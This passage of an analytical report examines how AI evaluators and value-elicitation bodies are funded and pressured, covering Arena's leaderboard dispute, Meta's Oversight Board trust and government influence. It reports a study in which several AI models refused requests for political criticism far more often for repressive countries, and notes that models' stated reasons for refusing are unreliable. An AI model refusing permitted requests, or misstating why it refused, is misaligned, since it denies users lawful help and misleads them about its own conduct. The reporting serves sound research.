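The ban on paying for a place is the best supported of these. Nobody has produced evidence of such a payment, and under its rules, Arena cannot pause or stop testing a public model once testing has begun. This prevents the kind of bargain that discredited credit ratings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities before the 2008 financial crisis and could go to another agency if refused the top grade. Risky mortgage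 securities ended up with top ratings. A lab cannot shop around for a place on Arena's public ranking, though it can choose who carries out its private evaluations.

The claim that the ranking is a charity is less convincing. A loss leader exists to attract customers to something else, and here the ranking and the paid evaluations use the same visitors. Arena's *FAQ* says the paid evaluations help labs "shape and improve their future products". A lab that pays gets no direct say over its rank, but it learns more about what Arena's voters like, which may help it rank higher.

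*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training on Arena data helps a model. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, the copies beat a comparison model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over. Arena objects that an AI judge graded the 500 prompts, whereas the live ranking uses human votes. The paper had already reported that results on this test correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained specially on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that the data help with similar prompts, but how many places a lab would gain in the live ranking is still unknown.

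New questions only partly protect the ranking from this kind of training. In a sample of prompts that Arena sent to the AI company Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

The premise about votes also leaves out Arena's own decisions. Arena chooses how often each model appears, when to retire it, and how many unreleased versions a lab may test. These choices are part of its criteria, and they led to a public dispute in the month Arena became a company.

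### Private tests and the best of 27

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 random comparisons from the live site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They found 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Arena did not require companies to publish their private variants' scores, so Meta could have tested all 27 and released only the most popular.

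Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even when no variant is better than the others. Every score includes some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. If 27 equally good variants have normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true value. This gap grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.2 standard errors for 5 variants to about 2.25 for 50.

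To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can still benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher score.

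The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. The margins in the test of identical copies were around 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 points and an average gain of 20 points for the best of 27. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of 10 for the best of 27. Most of the gap comes from the number of votes, since four times as many votes halve the standard error. On the 400-point scale commonly used for such ratings, a lead of 10 to 20 points means winning 51% to 53% of comparisons. Such a lead is weak evidence of quality, but it can move a model past several close competitors.

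Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, but their paper describes it inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena mainly objects that the simulation mixes two effects. A company may pick a variant that scored well by luck or one that voters actually prefer. Arena regards the second as a benefit, because a benchmark should help people find the best model.

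That defence is reasonable for a ranking of popularity but weaker for a body that claims to speak for the public's values. Angelopoulos estimates that a quarter of Arena's users develop software for a living. A lab that picks the favourite of 27 variants is fitting its model to these voters. Arena has nonetheless begun to describe its work as representing people. Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* tells visitors that their votes guide AI "towards your values" and that voting "allows us to represent people". In October 2026 Arena also released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

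Arena also replies that luck disappears as new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a 20-point error falls to 10 points once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to 2 points once it has nine times as many. The error is therefore largest at launch, when the lab announces the model's rank and the press reports it.

Part of the argument was over definitions. Arena objected to the claim that open-source models had received only 8.8% of the data, since its own figure for open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues were counting only fully open-source models. In their figures, these received 8.9%, and another 29.7% went to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training may be secret. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. Both sides accept that some models appear far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google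 and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka took part in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer this, and that it reweights the votes to keep the scores fair.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that several members of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which had models on the ranking. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors. Arena answered that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. But in the same reply Arena promised to "explicitly state" that every provider could test several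 variants, so a smaller lab might not have known this was allowed.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 2025, and Arena has logged changes to its methods since that July. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains the current rules, treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule covers more models than Arena first promised, because the original plan applied only to companies that tested more than ten at once, but it is vaguer because it replaces a threshold of 2,000 votes with "enough". A lab that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release.

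Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, but Arena has done neither. Labs may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any variants they dislike. The rules have also become less specific about how Arena might adjust the pairings. The version in force in April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of extra appearances for "new and/or leading public models", which the current version omits.

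None of this shows that Arena was captured. Private testing suited companies with many variants to try, but no one has documented a lab demanding it or threatening to leave. Payment cannot explain the practice, because Meta ran its 27 variants months before Arena had anything to sell. Singh and colleagues suggest that small concessions to large providers may have piled up over time. This would be plausible for an academic project that needed the labs' newest models to attract visitors. Arena's paid service has since also given it a financial reason to keep the same companies happy.

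### When a lab owns part of the body

Meta has a large stake in the labelling firm Scale AI. An owner can have a say in appointments and budgets without threatening anyone, and it keeps its stake after a quarrel, whereas a customer's influence depends on the organization believing that it might leave.

Scale AI also runs SEAL Showdown, a public ranking of models. *Who decides the best AI?* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it as a competitor to Arena that offers more detailed results by language, region and profession. Meta owns part of Scale AI, so Scale AI has a conflict of interest when it publishes scores for Meta and its rivals, whether or not Meta has ever tried to influence a score.

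Partial ownership by an AI lab can also make a labelling firm more dependent on that lab over time. Rival labs that buy labelling have to show the firm their prompts and guidelines, which can reveal what they are working on, so they may not want a competitor to own part of it. Suppose the owner provides 30% of the firm's income, rival labs 50%, and other customers 20%. If the rivals leave, the owner's share rises to 60% although it pays no more than before. The firm then has fewer customers who would object if it favoured the owner.

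### Other ways to pay

The cheapest precaution is to keep a reserve. A body needs savings equal to 9.6 months of spending to survive for a year without a payer who provides 80% of its income. If the payer provides 16%, it needs just under two months' worth. A small body can therefore protect itself by saving or finding more payers, and publishing each payer's share would let outsiders check whether it has done so. Neither saving nor finding more payers helps if all the payers want the same thing.

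A pooled fund separates paying for a study from choosing who carries it out. Kalkar and colleagues propose one for organizations that test AI systems. Companies would pay fees into the fund, and an administrator they do not control would choose the evaluator for each job. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the evaluator found. Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company whose field stands to gain from the proposal.

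Such a pool stops any one lab from punishing a body by withdrawing its money. But if payments are voluntary, the labs can still leave together, as the five payers could in the earlier example. Kalkar and colleagues raise this concern about the International Accord, a worker-safety agreement for clothing brands. Member brands fund it through sliding-scale fees, but brands are free not to join.

A compulsory levy removes that option. American law requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. AI evaluation has no equivalent yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent evaluators, but it does not require developers to hire one.

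Levies suit safety testing better than the collection of values. An administrator can use technical criteria to compare two bids to test a model for security flaws. But choosing between a survey on free expression and one on protecting children means deciding what the public gets asked, which gives whoever appoints the administrator a good deal of influence over the agenda. The fund could limit this influence by reserving some of its money for questions proposed by the public, or by paying two bodies with different methods to study the same subject.

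An endowment avoids annual negotiations, but it has to be large. A body that spends $2 million a year and draws 4% from its endowment needs $50 million. That may be realistic for an organization that runs surveys, but not for a site like Arena, which hosts tens of millions of conversations a month. Even Arena's whole $100 million seed round would yield only $4 million a year at that rate. If the endowment is too small, the body has to ask the founder for more, as Kalkar and colleagues note of the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. Investing the endowment in an ordinary stock fund would give the body a stake in the companies it judges.

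Another argument for public money is economic and does not depend on bias. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that a private producer of AI tests receives only part of the value that accurate tests create, because buyers, regulators and the public also rely on them. The producer therefore spends too little on accuracy. For example, if spending *I* on accuracy produces a total benefit of 20√*I*, the best amount to spend is 100, where one more unit of spending brings one more unit of benefit. A producer who receives half of the benefit will stop at 25. By this reasoning, even a body under no pressure will check less than the public would want.

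An organization can combine public and private money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees oversee and review its research independently of the sponsors. Each sponsor's funding limits the harm the other could do by withdrawing. A body funded mainly by government avoids the labs' influence but depends on the government instead. If a ministry provides 80% of the body's income and dislikes its survey on police use of AI, the ministry can leave the grant out of next year's budget.

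## Pressure from governments

A government can put pressure on an elicitation body by leaving its grant out of next year's budget, which is one of the milder options. Governments also write contract terms, own research institutes, control borders, and pass laws on what people may publish. The body should listen to some of what officials tell it and resist the rest, so it needs a way to tell which is which.

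### Persuasion, conditions and coercion

The simplest way is to ask what would happen if the body refused.

| Kind of pressure | Test |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Would the message have had the same effect if its author had no power over the body? |
| Condition | If the body declines, does it merely go without a benefit it had no claim to? |
| Coercion | If the body declines, does it lose something it already has, such as a licence, its premises or its director's right to live in the country? |

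Suppose a ministry writes to a survey group to argue that the group's sample contains too few rural people. If the group agrees, and would have taken the same letter just as seriously from a statistics professor, the ministry has persuaded it. If the ministry offers to pay for 500 more interviews if they take place in villages, it has set a condition. An official who mentions that the director's residence permit is due for review is coercing the group.

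Renewals are harder to classify. A body that has held the same grant for ten years has no legal claim to an eleventh, but its staff and plans depend on it. If the ministry closes the whole programme, the body loses a benefit along with everyone else. If the ministry drops only this body, a month after an unwelcome survey, the decision works as a punishment, and other grant holders will notice. The persuasion test is hard to apply for a similar reason, because a polite letter from the official who signs the grants may imply a threat.

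Funding conditions also differ in how much of an organization's work they cover. A ministry that pays for village interviews can reasonably require that they be held in villages. If it also demands a say over the organization's other surveys, it is asking for control over work it has not paid for.

### When a government may steer public values

There is a serious argument that elected governments should steer the values in AI systems. Somebody has to choose the defaults. Developers answer to their owners, and a survey of 1,000 people has little authority beyond its sampling method. An elected government answers to every adult citizen, and governments already settle contested questions of value when they set school curricula. On this view, a minister is entitled to overrule a survey about AI because nobody elected the people involved in it.

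The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, makes a narrower case. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but holds that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

The broad argument is weaker when the subject is the government itself. Voters can remove a bad government only if they can find out what it has done and what other people think of it. A government that steers surveys about its own record, or the way chatbots describe it, weakens the check that gave it authority.

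People abroad have a different complaint, that a developer may change a model to suit one government and then sell it in a hundred countries whose citizens have no say in the change. American officials make the same complaint about foreign governments. Rubio (2025), in *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, objected that foreign officials had acted against American companies and residents "when they have no authority to do so".

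Minorities can lose out even where elections are fair, and an election combines many issues into one vote. Someone who backed the winning party for its tax policy has not necessarily endorsed its view of how a chatbot should discuss gender. A survey can measure opinion on that question separately. Constitutions protect minorities largely by letting people challenge laws in court, which is harder when an official applies pressure through a contract term or a phone call.

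I think what survives is a right to direct the state's own money and institutions in the open.

 

A government may decide which models its offices buy, fund research on subjects it cares about, and set the remit of a body it creates by law. These powers don't entitle it to alter answers, keep itself off the list of subjects, or decide what a model tells people in other countries. When a state restricts expression, human rights law also requires the restriction to have a basis in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim, as a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Private pressure on a survey's director fails this test because it has no basis in law.

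### A grant with terms for the whole organization

In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the programming language Python, withdrew a $1.5 million proposal to the US National Science Foundation. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* explains that the agency had recommended the nonprofit's software-security project for funding, on the condition that the nonprofit affirm it would do no work on diversity, equity and inclusion, even with money from other sources. It withdrew because its mission includes supporting a diverse international community of programmers. Willison (2025) put its annual budget at less than $6 million, so the grant was worth more than a quarter of a year's budget.

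The clause was arguably narrower than the foundation's summary of it. TechRadar's *Python rejects $1.5m US government grant to avoid compromising ethics* quotes a ban on programmes that promote DEI or "discriminatory equity ideology in violation of Federal anti-discrimination laws". If the reference to the law qualifies the whole clause, the foundation only had to promise to obey the law. But the agency would have been the first to interpret the clause, and it could have reclaimed money after a breach. By then the foundation might have spent the grant, so the agency could have coerced it by threatening to demand back $1.5 million that it needed to keep running.

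An elicitation body would have particular trouble with such a clause, because it has to recruit extra members of small groups to measure their views accurately. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 3% of the population contributes about 30, and the margin of error on their answers is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 385 members of the group. The body would have to guess whether the agency regarded the extra recruitment as sound statistics or as DEI.

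In the discussion under the foundation's announcement, one commenter suggested a separate organization that would take government money for purely technical research. Another replied that the same restrictions could apply to any joint activity, so working with the Python foundation would become a risk. A third pointed to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays the salary of Python's release manager. An organization with grants from two governments can more easily refuse one of them.

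The Python Software Foundation later announced a gift of the same amount from Anthropic, $1.5 million over two years, also for security. This was a good outcome for a software foundation, but an elicitation body that made the same exchange would have replaced a government funder with a company whose models it judges.

### The takeover of a Russian pollster

The closest precedent is a Russian pollster, the All-Russia Center for the Study of Public Opinion (VTsIOM), which dates from the late 1980s. Like organizations that collect human values, pollsters ask people what they think and publish the answers. The state owned VTsIOM but did not fund it, according to RFE/RL (2003). It relied on commercial contracts, and its director, the sociologist Yury Levada, chose the survey topics with his team.

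In August 2003 Levada warned that this was about to end. The government was turning VTsIOM into a joint-stock company with a new board. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kremlin lobs another shot at marketplace of ideas* reported that officials from the Kremlin and various ministries replaced a board of professional sociologists. In September Levada left with most or all of a staff of 90 to 100 to start a new agency, later the Levada Center. The Moscow Times' *Levada Leaves VTsIOM for VTsIOM-A* reported that they could take little with them because almost everything they had bought over the years, including the computers and furniture, belonged to the state.

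People disagreed about the motive. A spokesman for the property ministry denied any political purpose and pointed out that the government was converting most of its 9,000 enterprises in the same way. One Moscow analyst thought Levada simply did not want to give up his post. Others noted that a parliamentary election was due in December and a presidential one in March. VTsIOM had recently found that 28% of Russians supported the war in Chechnya, while 57% wanted a negotiated settlement.

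The evidence that VTsIOM's criteria or outputs changed is weaker than the evidence for the takeover. The National Endowment for Democracy's *The Yuri Levada Analytical Center* says that a new board effectively suppressed unwelcome research, which prompted the staff to leave. Reports from the time suggest a different order of events. When Levada announced the departure, the board had met once, discussed bureaucratic matters and made no decision about the agency's future.

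Years later, The Moscow Times' *Don't Ask, Don't Tell* observed that the Levada Center's results mostly matched those of VTsIOM and the other large state-run pollster. This is evidence against crude falsification, but it does not rule out a change in which questions VTsIOM asked, because two pollsters can agree on every question they share while one avoids awkward subjects. Both would also miss the views of people who are afraid to speak frankly to any pollster.

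The Russian state pollster VTsIOM operated independently for 15 years but had no formal independence. In an article that the Russian party Yabloko reprinted, the ministry's spokesman called its independence "pure fiction", because its director, Yuri Levada, was a civil servant and the labour minister happened not to interfere. VTsIOM earned its own money, but this did not protect it, because the state owned it and could appoint a new board. A government cannot do this to an ordinary private nonprofit, but it may be able to do it to a body that collects values inside a ministry, a state institute or a public university.

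Levada's team kept its skills and reputation, and for a while it used the old logo. But the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, says the government blacklisted the new group, which lost its previous clients. Lilia Shevtsova of the Carnegie Moscow Center suggested in 2003 that the Kremlin might one day need Levada's team for an objective picture that "pocket" pollsters could not supply.

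### Entry bans on individuals

A government can put pressure on an organization by penalizing its staff, even if it cannot appoint the board. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five people from the country. DW names them as Thierry Breton, formerly the European Union's top technology regulator; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The department accused them of leading efforts to "coerce" American platforms into suppressing viewpoints they opposed, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department Imposes Visa Sanctions for Alleged Censorship*. The department used a law that lets it exclude foreigners whose entry could have serious foreign policy consequences.

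The accusation makes most sense for Breton, who had power over platforms as a regulator. A campaign group without such power can only persuade, unless a regulator backs it. The sanction was clearly coercive for Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States who lives in Washington and whose wife and child are American citizens. The other four lost the ability to visit the country.

The ban also led some noncitizen researchers whom the department had not named to halt or narrow their work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. The institute's lawyers represent the coalition of researchers that challenged the policy in *CITR v. Rubio* (2026), so this is one side's account, though the reaction is easy to believe. A survey designer on a visa at an elicitation body has reason to avoid questions that might annoy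 the government, and the body's published method may not reveal the omission.

The courts have given only partial protection. A judge blocked enforcement of the policy in July 2026. In September another judge dismissed Ahmed's own suit for lack of jurisdiction, but said Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*).

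### Pressing the developer instead

A government that cares what AI systems tell people can pressure the developer that would use an elicitation body's survey results, so it may not need to interfere with the body itself.

The "woke AI" order does this through purchasing. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks its contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

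Vought (2025) issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It mostly requires documents, and has no list of forbidden answers or pass mark. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), content filters and the vendor's own tests for political bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

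Hickok (2026) objects that the policy lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's, which warned that careless use of AI could deepen inequality and discrimination. A developer that followed its largest customer's idea of bias would have had to change its approach within a few years, regardless of what the public thought.

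A government is within its rights to set this policy as a condition on purchases. It is spending its own money under published rules, and the exception for visible judgments lets a developer comply by disclosing its principles. The order's weak point is that it calls for "neutrality" but names only one ideology. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI. The public constitution of 2023 had a principle against racism and sexism, and a company anxious about federal contracts might quietly leave out a principle like that. The survey would still be honest and its data public, but the result would have no effect on the model. There is no evidence that any developer has done this because of the order.

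A government can do more than refuse to buy from a company. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense classified the company as a "supply chain risk". According to Just Security, some commentators saw this as political retaliation. Such a classification is much closer to coercion than a refusal to buy, because it may also drive away the company's other customers.

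### Speech laws beyond their borders

Some governments go beyond contracts and make political criticism illegal. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran an experiment to see whether such laws affect AI models used in other countries.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. It sent ten models seven requests about each target, five times each. Two of the seven requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved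 violence. The Board sent the requests in English in March 2026, from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States. It collected 13,524 responses, and its automatic classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so it is much more certain that the odds were higher than how much higher they were. Refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of places for opinions or for requests involving violence.

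The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Its refusal of a request about Turkey's president included the claim that it applies the same rule to political figures everywhere. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about the Thai king mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not bind a user in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused.

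The study does not show that the laws caused the refusals, which could come from patterns in the training data, later training meant to make models cautious, or deliberate restrictions. Two results suggest that law is at most part of the explanation. Google made both Gemini models, but only one showed the gap, so a company-wide policy of obeying foreign law would not explain it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places, although Taiwan protects political speech. General caution about sensitive subjects fits that result better. The Board also tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so the chatbots people use may behave differently.

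DeepSeek's opinions look more like the result of a particular government's influence. When the Chinese company's two models answered whether there were good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities, they always said no. Across all three opinion questions, DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to China's authorities in 84% of its answers and to Turkey's in 2%. Both countries punish criticism, so caution about repressive states cannot explain the difference. A filter on DeepSeek's own website cannot explain it either, because the models ran on another company's servers. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of Chinese rules from that of Chinese training data.

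Unequal refusals affect people in a free country in much the same way whatever the cause. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who get less help with a flyer about events in China or Saudi Arabia than they would with one about Chile. An elicitation body could survey Australians, find that they want equal treatment for all governments, and deliver the finding to a developer without interference. The developer might still keep the unequal refusals for fear of losing a market, and the body would have no way of knowing why.

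The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, as some social media companies already do for requests about posts. The American purchasing guidance meets a small part of this request. Under it, an agency may ask a vendor about any changes the vendor made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", but nobody has to publish the answer. The question also doesn't cover changes made to satisfy the U.S. federal government itself.

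## Endowed trusts and Meta's Oversight Board

A funder can threaten to withdraw money only while it still controls the money. If an elicitation body received several years' income in advance, and the funder could not take it back, a ministry or lab could not immediately cut off its income over one unwelcome survey. The usual legal device for this is an irrevocable trust. One such trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, whose roughly 20 members decide whether disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads should stay up.

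### How an irrevocable trust works

The founder of a trust hands property to trustees, who must manage it according to a written deed. Most private trusts also have beneficiaries, the people for whom the trustees hold the property. Beneficiaries have a good reason to watch the trustees and can sue them for ignoring the deed. If the trust is irrevocable, the founder cannot cancel it and recover the property, even if the founder comes to dislike what the trustees do.

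A trust can also serve a purpose instead of particular people, but then no beneficiary can go to court. When the purpose is charitable, a public official can usually do so instead. In October 2019, Facebook, as Meta was then called, chose a "non-charitable purpose trust" under Delaware law. Delaware allows for an enforcer who can hold the trustees to the purpose, but Facebook's users are not beneficiaries, so they cannot sue as beneficiaries. According to Business Law Today (2019), Delaware law also lets a founder divide duties among trustees and alter, or in some cases remove, the trustees' legal obligations. How much protection a trust gives therefore depends on its deed.

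### Who controls what

Meta pays money into the trust. The trust owns an operating company, which signs the contracts with Board members and employs their staff. Three to six individual trustees run the trust alongside a bank or trust company that holds and invests the money. The same individuals manage the operating company with the Board's co-chairs. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook stressed that the contracts and staff would be separate from Facebook itself.

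Three documents divide up the powers: the Oversight Board's trust agreement (2025), the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) and the Oversight Board's charter (2023).

| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing trustees | Meta | Full control |
| Removing trustees | A majority of the other trustees, or Meta | Can require resignation without cause at set times |
| Appointing Board members | Members nominate, trustees appoint as managers | Can suggest candidates |
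| Removing Board members | Trustees, for breaches of the code of conduct | None |
| Setting the yearly budget | Trustees and co-chairs | Decides how much new money the trust receives |
| Choosing cases | A committee of Board members | Can refer cases, and limits which content is eligible |
| Amending the charter | Trustees and a majority of the Board | Must agree |

Board members are well protected. They serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and nobody may remove them because of a ruling. Meta picked the first co-chairs and helped choose the first members, but the Board has since nominated its own members. In 2026, fellow members selected Khaled Mansour as a co-chair and the trustees confirmed him, according to Carozza and San Martín's *Oversight Board Leadership Update*.

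The trustees are less secure. Their first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of a renewed one. It can therefore do so in 18 of the 36 months of a renewed term. An amendment in December 2025 appears to have extended the second period from six months to twelve, so the earlier total would have been 12 months. A trustee who resigns gives up pay of $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation since 2019. Trustees have no role in rulings, but they approve the budget and can reject a nominated member. The risk of being told to resign could affect those decisions even if Meta never uses the power.

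Meta also kept a veto over structural changes, so the trustees need its consent to amend the trust agreement, form a new company, or move money to another trust. Some of this is reasonable, since a veto can stop trustees from diverting the money to unintended uses. But the veto becomes important if Meta and the Board separate. The trust's purpose covers "one or more online platforms", so the trustees could in principle fund a similar body for other companies, but they would need Meta's consent to set up a new company to do it. If they decided that the trust's purpose could no longer be fulfilled, Meta would help choose which free-expression organizations received the remaining money.

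Meta also knows more than the public about how long the money will last. The corporate trustee must send Meta financial statements by the third day of each month. Once Meta has accepted them, the trustee can choose whether to publish them.

The Board has sole discretion to accept or reject a case, but it cannot hear cases about private messages, WhatsApp or decisions that Meta makes under a legal obligation. Meta can amend this part of the bylaws after consulting the Board, although it needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to remove a power it has already granted. Meta can also refuse to supply information that it judges the Board does not reasonably need.

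### Money paid in and money promised

Meta's payments to the trust have shrunk, although the published figures are incomplete.

| Date | Reported commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| July 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year for three years |
| May 2026 | $13 million |

The first two figures come from the Oversight Board's *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*, which describes the money as irrevocable and usable only for the trust's purpose. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) called the second a three-year commitment, which averages $50 million a year.

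Sources differ on Meta's 2024 funding for the Oversight Board's trust. In the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the chair of the trust describes "a contribution of $30 million" that would fund operations through 2027. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years, or at least $90 million in total. Both could be right if the $30 million was the first instalment of a longer pledge. The difference matters because only money that has reached the trust is irrevocable.

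Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported on 2 April 2026 that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding them after 2028 (the date is from Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*, 2026). It also reported that Meta had already cut its funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and that staff were expecting another round of layoffs. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, part of the Board's 2026 funding must have been promised but not yet paid into the trust, because Meta could not have cut money that was already there.

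Eight weeks later the Board announced additional funding from Meta. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure operations through 2028, but gave no amount. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites Reuters for the figure of $13 million. Tolomia (2026), citing Engadget, reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta had transferred only half of the sum for 2028.

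Nobody has reported Meta recovering any money it paid into the trust, so the trust's central promise has held. But the trust agreement leaves every renewal to Meta's "sole and absolute discretion", and Meta may ignore any amount the trustees recommend. The Board usually knows that it can operate for the next two or three years, which protects it from sudden punishment after one ruling, but it does not know how large it will be after that. If the $13 million had to pay for all of 2028, the Board would have about a quarter of the $50 million a year implied by the 2022 commitment, though savings in the trust may raise that figure.

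The trust can legally last forever, but it has never held enough money to fund the Board permanently. An annual budget of $50 million would require a $1.25 billion endowment at a 4% annual draw. At that rate, the $280 million that Meta had committed by 2022 would have yielded $11.2 million a year if the trustees had invested all of it and spent only the return. Instead, the money paid for a larger Board for a limited time, so Meta and the trustees had to negotiate again.

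### What the Board has achieved

The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, according to Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Meta must carry out a decision unless doing so could break the law. Each decision covers one post, but Meta also applies it to identical posts in a similar context when it judges this feasible.

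Meta has complied with the Board's decisions even when doing so was risky. In an interview for *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino recalled that the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, appeared to threaten political opponents. Board members feared that Hun Sen might throw Facebook out of the country. Meta disagreed with their reading of the speech but removed the video.

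The Board decides very few of the appeals it receives. By July 2022 users had submitted more than a million, and the Board had decided 25 cases, or fewer than one for every 40,000 appeals. Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, thinks the common criticism of this low number is misguided, because many appeals concern plain mistakes that Meta is willing to reverse. Yoshino also thinks the Board's recommendations matter more than its rulings, since a recommendation can change how Meta handles every later post of the same kind.

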